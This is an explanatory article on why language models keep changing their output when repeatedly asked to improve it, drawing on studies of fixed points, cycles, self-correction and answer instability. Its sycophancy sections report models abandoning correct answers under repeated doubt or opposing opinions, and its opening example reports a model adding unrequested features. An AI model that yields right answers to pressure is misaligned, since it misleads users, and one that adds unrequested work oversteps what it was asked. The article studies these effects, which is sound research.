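# Non-idempotence of large language models: why asking a model to improve its own answer changes the output

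## What idempotence means for a language model

An operation is idempotent if doing it a second time changes nothing. Large language models are mostly not idempotent when asked to improve their own work. A second request changes the text again, and a fifth often does too, even though nobody has added any new facts. These changes sometimes improve the answer and sometimes make a correct answer wrong.

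In January 2025, Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a good example, an experiment that the data scientist Max Woolf describes in *write better code* (2025). Woolf gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, an interview-style task. It had to write Python code that takes a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and finds the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. The first program was correct and ran in 657 milliseconds. Woolf then replied "write better code" four times and timed each new program.

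The first revision ran 2.7 times as fast as the original. The second crashed, but ran 5.1 times as fast as the original after Woolf fixed it by hand. The third needed no fixes but was only 4.1 times as fast, and it brought back a clumsy way of adding up digits that the first revision had removed. By then Woolf suspected diminishing returns. The fourth ran in about 6 milliseconds, roughly 100 times as fast as the original, and added features nobody had asked for, including metrics logging and a decorated table of results.

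A separate run, in which Woolf gave detailed instructions and threatened a $100 fine for code that was not fully optimized, produced a more worrying error. The first program was correct and 59 times as fast as the original from the other run. The second was slower than the first and used a trick that summed a number's hexadecimal (base 16) digits instead of its decimal ones. It would miss 3,999, the smallest number whose decimal digits sum to 30, because 3,999 is F9F in hexadecimal and those digits sum to 39. The error remained through two more rounds of the same request and was fixed only when Woolf pointed to the digit sum and asked for a correction.

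Models have improved a great deal since then. Willison (2026) reported that by February 2026 Woolf was using coding agents to rebuild scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in another programming language. But a request to improve an answer still has the same structure, which is why further requests can keep changing the result.

### Doing it twice

An operation f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every input x. Sorting a list alphabetically is idempotent because sorting it again changes nothing. Following the instruction "Cut this by a tenth" is not idempotent, because each repetition shortens the text further. A text of 1,000 words shrinks to 900, then to 810, then to 729, and eventually very little is left.

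"Cut this by a tenth" is not idempotent, because each repetition shortens the text again. "Cut this to at most 900 words" is idempotent, provided the editor leaves a short enough text alone, because it sets a condition that the text can meet. "Write better code" is also not idempotent, because it doesn't specify when code is good enough.

The definition is strict, since a single input for which the second application changes the result is enough to break it. Hardly any request to a language model will meet it for every possible text. Someone running a revision step therefore learns little from "not idempotent" alone, and it is more useful to ask how much the text changes, how many rounds the changes continue, and whether they improve it.

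### What the model receives

A language model produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) formally describes a model as a function from an input string to a probability distribution over output strings, where a call returns one string drawn from that distribution. Two calls with the same input can therefore return different texts.

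Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Higher values increase the chance of choosing less likely tokens. Not every model still offers this setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

A language model retains nothing between calls, although external memory may hold a record of earlier inputs and outputs (*Agent Identity Evals*, 2025). OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers so that the developer doesn't have to send it again, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input on every new request. The conversation continues because either the developer or OpenAI gives the model the earlier text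 again each time.

A request to improve an answer is therefore a new input, typically made up of the question, the existing answer and an instruction. Willison says he used to be surprised that telling a model to do better worked at all. It made sense to him because models are stateless, so the request amounts to giving the model some code and asking for ways to improve it, and it hardly matters that the same model wrote the code. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* likewise states that the earlier "assistant" turns in a conversation need not have come from Claude and that a developer can write them by hand.

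A *pass* is one call that takes an existing answer and returns a revised one. The *refinement operator* is the map from one version of a text to the next, which the model, the prompt and the decoding settings (such as temperature) together determine. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, write it as a recurrence, Vₜ₊₁ = R(Vₜ), where Vₜ is the text after t passes and R is the operator. Changing the model, the prompt or the settings gives a different operator, and the user can't see some of these changes. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) lists the exact internal version of the model and any hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds) among the factors that affect the output. A provider who updates either one changes the operator, even if the user's script stays the same.

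### Two ways to run the passes

Whoever designs the protocol chooses how much history to include in each input. In a *memoryless protocol*, the model receives only the latest version and the instruction at each pass. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement, using the same prompt template every time. In a *full-history protocol*, the model also receives the original question and all earlier turns. Woolf used this kind of protocol in his experiment, sending back the whole conversation with every "write better code".

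Under the memoryless protocol, the model doesn't see the original question unless the instruction repeats it. A model given only a program and a request to improve it can't check that the program still solves the original task. The full-history protocol includes the question, but it also includes earlier mistakes, which can carry over into later answers.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off on real multi-turn chats in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered with different amounts of the history in view, and GPT-5 judged the replies. Keeping only the most recent exchange often did as well as keeping everything, while removing the history entirely did much worse. Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. In one chat, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and later asked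 for a rival method, t-SNE, instead. When the model could see its earlier answer, it reused a distance measure from the UMAP code and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code without that answer.

These findings apply only partly to repeated revision. In the same study, 36.4% of user turns were largely self-contained, so the history hardly mattered for them. But in a chain of "improve this" requests, every turn depends on the previous answer. In both cases, an old answer in the input affects the next one whether or not anyone wants it to.

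The protocols also differ in what an unchanged pass implies. Suppose the operator always gives the same output for the same input, and a pass returns the text unchanged. Under the memoryless protocol, the next input is identical to the last, so every later pass will return the same text. Under the full-history protocol, the next input has one more answer and one more request to improve, so the model may well produce a different text.

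### Idempotence is not determinism

An operation is *deterministic* if it gives the same output each time it receives the same input. It is *idempotent* if sending its output back in returns that output unchanged. An operation can have either property without the other. People often confuse the two, which leads them to the wrong remedy.

| | Idempotent | Not idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | Sorting a list alphabetically. | Rephrasing a sentence with greedy decoding, where "begin" becomes "start" and the next pass turns it back. |
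| **Not deterministic** | Drawing one name at random from a list. The draw varies, but drawing again from the resulting one-name list returns the same name. | Asking a model at a high temperature to improve an essay. Repeating the call gives a different essay, and so does sending the essay back. |

The top right cell occurs in practice. Geng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rephrase the sentence "We begin with a prologue" and then repeatedly rephrase its own output. The model always chose the most likely token, so each step was predictable. It returned "We start with a prologue", then the original sentence, then "start" again, and was still alternating at the sixth round, where the printed example ends.

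Setting the temperature to 0 makes a pass more repeatable (though hosted models can still vary slightly), but it doesn't guarantee that another pass will leave the output unchanged. Woolf ran his first experiment at temperature 0, and all four requests changed the program.

### Fixed points, exact and approximate

A *fixed point* is a text that the refinement operator returns unchanged. An operator is idempotent exactly when every text it outputs is a fixed point. Most refinement operators are not idempotent, but they may still have some fixed points, and repeated passes may reach one.

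Some operators are *eventually idempotent*, meaning that there is a number n such that nothing changes after the nth pass, whatever the starting text. Ordinary idempotence is the case where n is 1. Using find-and-replace to turn every pair of spaces into a single space is eventually idempotent for documents with no more than eight spaces in a row. A run of eight spaces becomes four, then two, then one, so three passes are always enough.

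Qwen's alternation between "begin" and "start" is a *cycle*, a small set of versions that repeated passes rotate through. An operator with a cycle is not eventually idempotent for any n. Cycles of two are easy to miss because someone who saved only every second version of that sentence would see the same words each time and conclude that the text had settled.

Exact equality is a strict standard for prose, because a model may keep moving commas long after it has stopped making substantive changes. An *approximate fixed point* is a text that further passes change by less than a stated small amount. Wu and colleagues measure the change by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. They count a text as approximately fixed when this ratio stays below 0.02 and the word count changes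 by less than 3% for two passes in a row.

Such a threshold measures how much the text changes, regardless of how the changes affect its meaning. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, 0.02 allows nearly 30 characters of edits, enough to insert "not" or alter a reported figure. Small changes can also add up. Ten passes that each alter just under 2% of a text, all in different places, could together change almost a fifth of it.

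A single unchanged pass deserves some suspicion as well. When Wu and colleagues put 50 scientific abstracts through ten passes at temperature 0, every abstract had at least one pass that changed nothing, yet four of the 50 still changed on the last pass. Their protocol was memoryless apart from the title, which stayed the same throughout, so a truly deterministic operator could not have done that. (How fast such chains settle is a question for "Where repeated revision leads".)

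### When the output is random

If a pass draws its output at random, idempotence can be defined for the probabilities as well as for the text itself. The *transition matrix* P records the probability that one pass turns any given version of the text into any other. Multiplying P by itself gives P², which records the corresponding probabilities for two passes. The process is idempotent if P² = P, meaning that two passes have the same transition probabilities as one. David Blackwell introduced this definition in 1942 in "Idempotent Markoff chains", whose abstract is reproduced in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica. The definition fits the memoryless protocol, where the probabilities for the next version depend only on the latest one. With full history, they can also depend on what came before it.

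For a deterministic operator, P² = P is equivalent to f(f(x)) = f(x), because each row of P contains a single 1. A stochastic operator can satisfy P² = P and still change its output when applied a second time.

If a model receives the question along with its earlier answer but its output does not depend on that answer, each pass is a fresh attempt at the question. The chance of producing version j, written q(j), is then the same whatever version went in. The chance of going from version i to version j in two passes, through some intermediate version k, is the sum over all k of q(k) × q(j). Since the q(k) add up to 1, this sum equals q(j), the chance for a single pass. So P² = P, and the model is idempotent in Blackwell's sense.

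Suppose a model draws each answer independently from three possibilities, with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two answers in a row match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so 62% of passes change the answer. A real essay has so many possible wordings that practically every pass would change it. Now suppose the first two answers are right and the third is wrong. After any number of passes, the chance that the current answer is right is 80%. Yet each later pass has a 16% chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and an equal chance of the reverse. The answer can therefore change from right to wrong within a single conversation, even though the share of right answers across thousands of conversations stays at about 80%.

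Successive versions can also match almost every time even though the operator is not idempotent. For example, an operator might have a 99% chance of returning a certain text unchanged and a 1% chance of dropping a caveat that no later pass restores. P² is then not equal to P, because the chance of having lost the caveat is 1% after one pass and 1.99% after two, and it rises to about 63% after 100. A quick comparison of two successive versions would usually miss this.

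## Why a request to improve changes an answer without new information

A request to improve an answer gives the model no new facts about the question, but it makes the model process the question and the answer again. On this second pass, the model can find an error it missed the first time. It can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, particularly when the request suggests that something is wrong.

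### Information and computation

Someone can have enough information to answer a question without having worked out the answer. The number 8,051 is all anyone needs to find its factors, but most people would take a while to find 83 and 97. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is much quicker. A second pass can benefit from this difference between finding an answer and checking one. While a model is writing its first answer, it has no finished answer to check, but on the second pass it can compare the whole answer with the question.

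Further processing can't add information about the world beyond what the question and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) contain. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A model that never learned someone's birthday can't work it out by reconsidering, except by a lucky guess. But if the weights contain the date and the first attempt failed to retrieve it, another attempt might succeed.

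*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gain. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each one, judged whether its answer was correct, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers used greedy decoding throughout, so the gain didn't come from a second random draw. The answers also had no written reasoning for the model to recheck.

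The model still missed most of its errors, confirming 68% of its wrong answers along with 98% of its right ones. When it flagged an error, it nearly always changed the answer. Of the 856 wrong answers it changed, about a third became right and the rest became different wrong answers.

Further processing can also do more harm than good. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged the answers of two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of cases where they had been right, but reached the right answer in only 12.5% and 14% of cases where they had been wrong. Whether overall accuracy rises depends on these two rates and on how many answers were right to begin with ("Working out whether a second pass raises or lowers accuracy" gives the formula).

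### An instruction that assumes a fault

The request "Improve this answer" implies that the answer could be better, and it doesn't include the option to leave a good answer alone. A model trained to follow instructions will usually change something, even if that means adding unrequested features, as in Woolf's experiment.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) tested the effect of such wording on questions with known answers. One prompt asked models to "find problems" with their answers, while a neutral one asked them to check whether the answer was correct or incorrect and act accordingly. At temperature 0, the neutral prompt raised the accuracy of every model tested. The "find problems" prompt lowered it for some models on some tests, although for others the wording made little difference. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may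 be different now. ("Deciding when to revise, when to stop and which version to keep" compares five revision prompts.)

The request also changes the model's internal computation. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that prompts asking a model to reconsider the ethics of its output shifted its hidden representations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in directions that the researchers could interpret. Adding the same shifts directly, without the prompt, steered the output even further. A request can therefore change an answer without containing any facts about the question.

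### Nine rounds of doubt

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, tested how repeated doubt affects a model's answers. After asking a question, they sent one follow-up ("Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong") nine times in a row. They added no other information and set the temperature to 0. The main experiment used 2,985 multiple-choice questions from MathQA, a collection of math word problems. The table gives the accuracy of the first answers and the lowest accuracy on any later turn.

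| Follow-up | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Choosing the worst of nine turns exaggerates the decline, because accuracy went up and down between turns. In a control experiment, He and colleagues put 500 of the questions to Gemini 1.5 Flash nine times without any follow-up phrase. Accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, which gives some idea of the size of the exaggeration. The declines in the table range from 4.8 to 12.4 points, so the follow-ups probably caused most of them.

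In the main experiment, the models could also reply only with a letter, so each turn added pressure but hardly any reasoning. Accuracy still fell in a smaller experiment, where Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o could reason step by step and each of five follow-ups came with a reworded version of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on MathQA fell from 80.4% to a low of 50.0% when the follow-up began "You are wrong", and by 9 to 10 points with milder phrases. GPT-4o was steadier, losing 2.5 to 5.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

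On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, repeated doubt had the opposite effect. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose roughly two points from about 10%. He and colleagues suggest that random switching may explain this. If a model guesses among five options, each new guess has a 20% chance of being right, so accuracy that starts at 10% will tend to rise even if the model never finds an error.

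He and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether Gemma 3 4B would change its answer on the next turn. They balanced the test cases so that guessing would score 0.50. For "Think again", the reported score rose from 0.50 at the start of the network to 0.89 by the third layer, while for "You are wrong" it never exceeded 0.58. "Are you sure?" led to too few changes to train a probe. The result comes from one small model and one dataset, but it suggests that some changes are predictable before the model writes anything.

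All these models are now old, and several were small even for their time. Newer models change their answers less in response to mild doubt. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral stories. Each model judged whether an action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang then asked for its final answer again, either after a line of pushback or with that line deleted, and compared the two.

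On average, "Are you sure?" changed only two or three more answers per hundred than the version without pushback. Firmer disputes, such as "I don't think your answer is right", changed about eight more, and stating the opposite opinion changed 12 to 13 more. GPT-6 Astra's verdict differed from its usual one only twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?". These figures aren't directly comparable with the MathQA declines, because Huang and Zhang sent a single follow-up and, for the moral stories, measured whether the verdict changed rather than whether it was correct.

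### Why models yield

People usually ask "Are you sure?" when they doubt an answer, and models often change their answers in response. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. A common explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, which tend to reward agreement.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers compared 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to released assistants. When a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up more right answers than its base model did, even on questions where the two were about equally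 certain.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. In most of these histories, sycophancy appeared before the later stages of training, which then increased or reduced it. In OLMo 3 7B, for example, an opposing opinion had a much larger effect once the developers added instruction-style data partway through pretraining.

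Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models had produced, whereas Huang and Cai wrote the models' first verdicts for them, including wrong ones. A model might abandon a verdict more easily if it would not have reached that verdict itself. Training on human approval is probably one reason models yield when challenged, but it is unlikely to be the only one.

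It is reasonable for a model to change some answers when a person objects, because the objection can be evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would object to 120 wrong ones and 80 right ones, so an answer that draws an objection would have only a 40% chance of being right. A script that sends "Are you sure?" after every answer provides no evidence of error, so the chance stays at 80%. A model that responds to the script as it would to a person's objection will abandon right answers too often.

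The same pushback can also make one model redo its work and another give in. Huang and Zhang tested this with arithmetic problems that required following two counters through many steps. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies. Under four of the six politely worded challenges, it did so in 70% to 91%, and most of those replies reached the right answer. When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched sides in 98% of the replies that showed no work, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

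Written reasoning doesn't always keep a model from switching to a wrong answer, though. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models with eight turns of pushback. The stronger models most often failed by keeping their reasoning correct but switching their final answer to a wrong option, so someone who read only the reasoning would miss the change.

### How firmly the model held its answer

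Yao and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds its answer by the *gap* between the log-probability of that answer and that of an alternative. A user's suggestion reduces this gap by an amount they call the *push*. The model switches to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

For example, suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.3. The gap between their log probabilities is ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.7. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01, the gap is about 4.6. A request that shifts the gap by 1 toward the alternative would change the model's preferred answer in the first case but not in the second.

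Huang and Zhang's results on moral stories fit this pattern. Before applying any pressure, they drew 21 answers to each story from every model. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on stories where at least four answers disagreed with the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. But most stories had unanimous answers, and these stories still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

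Low confidence is only part of the explanation. When an objection named an alternative, most of the trained models in Yao and colleagues' study gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. High confidence after a revision is also poor evidence that the revision was correct. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a right answer had given it an average probability of 0.90, and they then gave the wrong replacement 0.92.

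Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations at the line break immediately after its answer, before the instruction to check that answer, predicted which errors the model would later flag. The activations were a better predictor than the model's stated confidence or the probabilities of its answer tokens. To test whether the model used this signal, the researchers scrambled the answer in its input, which almost eliminated its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability.

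Predicting which revisions would succeed was harder. Kumaran and colleagues measured how often a predictor ranked a successful revision above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. The model's activations scored 0.61, while its stated confidence scored 0.52. The activations did better on a second task and in a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. But most users of a commercial model can't read its activations, so they must rely on weaker signals.

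### The earlier answer as an anchor

An earlier answer in the input makes the next one more likely to match it. Huang and Zhang measured this on their arithmetic problems by asking models for the final answer again without any pushback. On the longest problems, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers, whereas fresh attempts at the same problems would have disagreed with the earlier answer 27% to 41% of the time. Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers.

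Written reasoning can make a model more likely to keep an answer, whether or not the reasoning is right. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 either a wrong answer alone or the same answer with a derivation containing an error. The derivation reduced the effect of the two disputes they tried by 29 and 41 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the flawed derivation in 57% and 38% of its replies, but abandoned a correct one in only 6% and 4%. The result partly depended on the conditions, and it was unclear whether a correct derivation protected the answer on a new set of problems.

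A model anchored to its first answer can still abandon it when criticized. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both tendencies in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it, and so less willing to change it. But they also gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed.

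Criticism can be especially persuasive when a model is told that it wrote the criticism itself. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, without any user claiming to disagree. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, and the other models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3%. When the prompt added that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session, GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4%. The rate rose for all seven models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may be lower with reasoning on. But the risk applies to any system in which a model criticizes and then revises its own answer, since a mistaken criticism can displace a correct answer.

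### Errors that models leave in place

Models also make the opposite mistake of leaving an error alone when they could fix it. Tsui (2025) studied this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. The simplest errors were answers such as "3" to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", while others came from multi-step math problems.

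Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as 1 − (the correction rate for errors in the model's reply) / (the correction rate for errors in the user's message). If a model fixed 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot would be 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the word doesn't identify the error or give the right answer. The models evidently could fix many of these errors but didn't start checking.

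Tsui links the problem to training data, since the example replies that people write for models rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction. Reasoning models, which learn from whether their final answers are right, did not show the same blind spot. All the errors in the benchmark were planted. The simplest are mistakes a model is unlikely to make itself, but one of the three sets used wrong solutions that a model had written.

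*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to *role labels*, which chat software uses to mark each piece of text as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system. The researchers planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory in the system message.

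The labels made a large difference. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the false claim 16.7% of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and 70% of the time when it also appeared as a stored memory. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 percentage points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside label produced a statistically significant gain, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points.

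But changing the label had little effect on the accuracy of the models' final answers. The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues also used only about 30 problems per combination and selected ones where the model had initially failed to correct the claim. Models that already flagged most of their errors gained much less. The labels therefore explain why a model may say nothing about an error in its own work, but changing them isn't a general way to make its answers more accurate.

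### Open-ended and multiple-choice answers

The form of the answer also affects how easily it changes. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions about ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The models then reviewed their previous responses for up to five rounds.

Open-ended answers changed much more often than multiple-choice ones. In the first round or two, many of the changes to open-ended answers fixed errors, but later rounds increasingly turned right answers into wrong ones as the text drifted from the question. Right multiple-choice answers mostly stayed right, but wrong ones rarely became right. Rahmani and colleagues call this tendency "logit inertia" (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). In both formats, accuracy was mostly flat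 after the first two rounds.

Part of the difference may come from length. A multiple-choice answer changes only if another option becomes more likely than the current one, whereas a long text can change in many places. If each word in a 300-word answer had an independent 1% chance of changing, the whole text would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of staying the same. Most changes might be harmless, but each round would add to the risk of losing something important.

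Grading may also explain some of the gap, because Rahmani and colleagues used language models to judge the open-ended answers. A judge could mark two phrasings of the same answer differently, which would count as a change from right to wrong. Multiple-choice answers aren't always stable either, since models also changed their answers to He and colleagues' MathQA questions, which were multiple-choice. He and colleagues pressed the models to reconsider, while Rahmani and colleagues only asked for a review, so the multiple-choice format may protect less against changes when the request implies that the answer is wrong.

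## Where repeated revision leads: fixed points, cycles and continued change

When a model repeatedly revises a text, the text may stop changing, cycle through a few versions or keep taking new forms. Researchers have observed all three outcomes. Which one occurs depends on the model, the prompt, the randomness of the decoding and the text.

### Tracing a sequence of versions

Tracing a sequence means running the same refinement operator repeatedly from a starting text V₀ and saving every version. The size of each pass is its normalized edit distance Δₜ, the number of edits that turn Vₜ into Vₜ₊₁ divided by the length of the longer version, so Δ₀ is the size of the first pass.

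Δ alone doesn't show whether a model is repeating a cycle or still finding new wordings. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternates between "We begin with a prologue." and "We start with a prologue." Each sentence has 25 characters, and turning "begin" into "start" takes five substitutions, so Δ is 5/25 = 0.20 on every pass. Comparing versions two passes apart reveals the cycle, because the distance between them is 0.

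It therefore helps to compare each version with the one two passes earlier as well.

| Distance between neighbours | Distance between versions two passes apart | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Fixed point |
| Stays above 0 | Falls to 0 | Cycle of two versions |
| Stays above 0 | Stays above 0 | Longer cycle or continued change |

A test for exact repeats can detect longer cycles. Geng and colleagues compare each output with every earlier one and record the first pass on which an old sentence returns. Under a memoryless protocol with a deterministic operator, one repeat means the chain will keep cycling. If V₇ is identical to V₄, then V₈ must be identical to V₅, and the chain will repeat the same three versions indefinitely. If the output is random, the pass after a repeat may still produce a new version.

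### Scientific abstracts that settled

Wu and colleagues provide the clearest example of a text settling down. They had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. With its reasoning turned off, the model revised each abstract ten times in a row at temperature 0 and, in a separate run, ten times at the default temperature. They also ran 15 abstracts from ICML 2020 at temperature 0 to check whether the result depended on recent writing habits.

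| | 2025, temperature 0 | 2025, default temperature | 2020, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached an exact fixed point | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Average passes to an exact fixed point | 2.60 | 4.66 | 3.00 |
| Average passes to an approximate fixed point | 1.38 | 2.42 | 1.67 |
| Average edit on the tenth pass | 0.0003 | 0.0055 | 0.0010 |
| Unchanged on the tenth pass | 92% | 56% | 80% |

Wu and colleagues count a text as an exact fixed point once a single pass returns it unchanged. This is a weak test when the output is random. At the default temperature, 22 of the 50 abstracts still changed on the tenth pass, but only three had changed on every pass, so at least 19 had come back unchanged at some point and then changed again.

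Most of the editing happened early. At the default temperature, the average edit closely follows the curve

Δₜ ≈ A·e^(−kt) + c

with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070. The constant c is the level at which the edits eventually flatten out, A is how far the first edit exceeds that level, and k determines how quickly the excess shrinks. Since e^(−0.923) is about 0.40, the excess falls by about 60% with each pass.

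| Pass | t | Calculation | Expected edit | Characters changed in a 1,500-character abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0585 + 0.0070 | 0.0655 | 98 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0585 × 0.158 + 0.0070 | 0.0162 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0585 × 0.0249 + 0.0070 | 0.0085 | 13 |

According to the formula, edits would continue forever at an average of about ten characters. That average includes abstracts that had stopped changing. On the tenth pass, the average edit was 0.0055 but only 44% of the abstracts changed, so those that did must have changed by 0.0125 on average, or about 19 characters in an abstract of 1,500.

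The curve summarizes ten passes but doesn't prove that a text must settle. Settling is guaranteed for a *contraction*, an operator that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed proportion, because repeating it leads to the same fixed point from any start. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody can verify the conditions of such theorems when the operator is a language model revising text. A good editor couldn't be a contraction over all texts, because repeating it would eventually turn every text into the same one.

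Both the prompt and the choice of texts probably helped the revisions settle. The prompt instructed GPT-5.5 to revise only where this would genuinely improve the text, to leave a sentence unchanged if it was already optimal, and to avoid needless synonym swaps. The abstracts were also finished, published work. At temperature 0, the first pass changed only 5.9% of the text of the 2025 abstracts and 7.6% of the 2020 ones. A rough draft might take longer to settle.

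Wu and colleagues also checked whether the abstracts improved. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, compare the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs. It rated the tenth revision best every time and gave it 5 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness and style. On the same criteria, the first revision averaged 4.7, 4.2 and 4.1, and the original averaged 4.0, 3.9 and 3.5. All three versions scored 5 for technical fidelity.

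This is weak evidence of quality, since it comes from one AI judge scoring ten abstracts, with no human experts. The judge may favor the same style as GPT-5.5. The perfect scores for fidelity could mean that it missed small changes in meaning, which can accumulate over many passes (see "What many passes do to facts, hedges and details").

### Paraphrases that alternated

Repeated paraphrasing led to a cycle instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models, including GPT-4o and several open models, paraphrase English texts for 15 rounds, with each round starting from the previous round's output. The versions soon began to alternate between two groups, and each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one it paraphrased.

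In one example, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7, the model called the filibuster a "safeguard" that stopped a majority from "dominating" the minority. In round 8, it changed these words to "protection" and "overpowering", and in round 9 it changed them back. The sentences from rounds 7 and 9 still differed, because round 9 kept the word "simple", which the model had added before "majority" in round 8. Such cycles are approximate, and the text can still change slowly as it alternates.

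Wang and colleagues measure the alternation with a *periodicity degree*, τ. They take the normalized edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, average these distances over the whole chain, and subtract the result from 1:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

τ is 1 if the text returns exactly every second round. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, a direct paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, which would correspond to a τ of 0.32.

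But a high τ doesn't prove there is a cycle. A text that has stopped changing is identical to its version from two rounds earlier, so a fixed point also gives a τ of 1. A chain that changes by 2% per pass would have a τ of at least about 0.96 even if it never returned to an old version. To tell these cases apart, Wang and colleagues also plotted the distance between every pair of versions. The plots show a checkerboard pattern, in which the even-numbered versions resemble one another and so do the odd-numbered ones.

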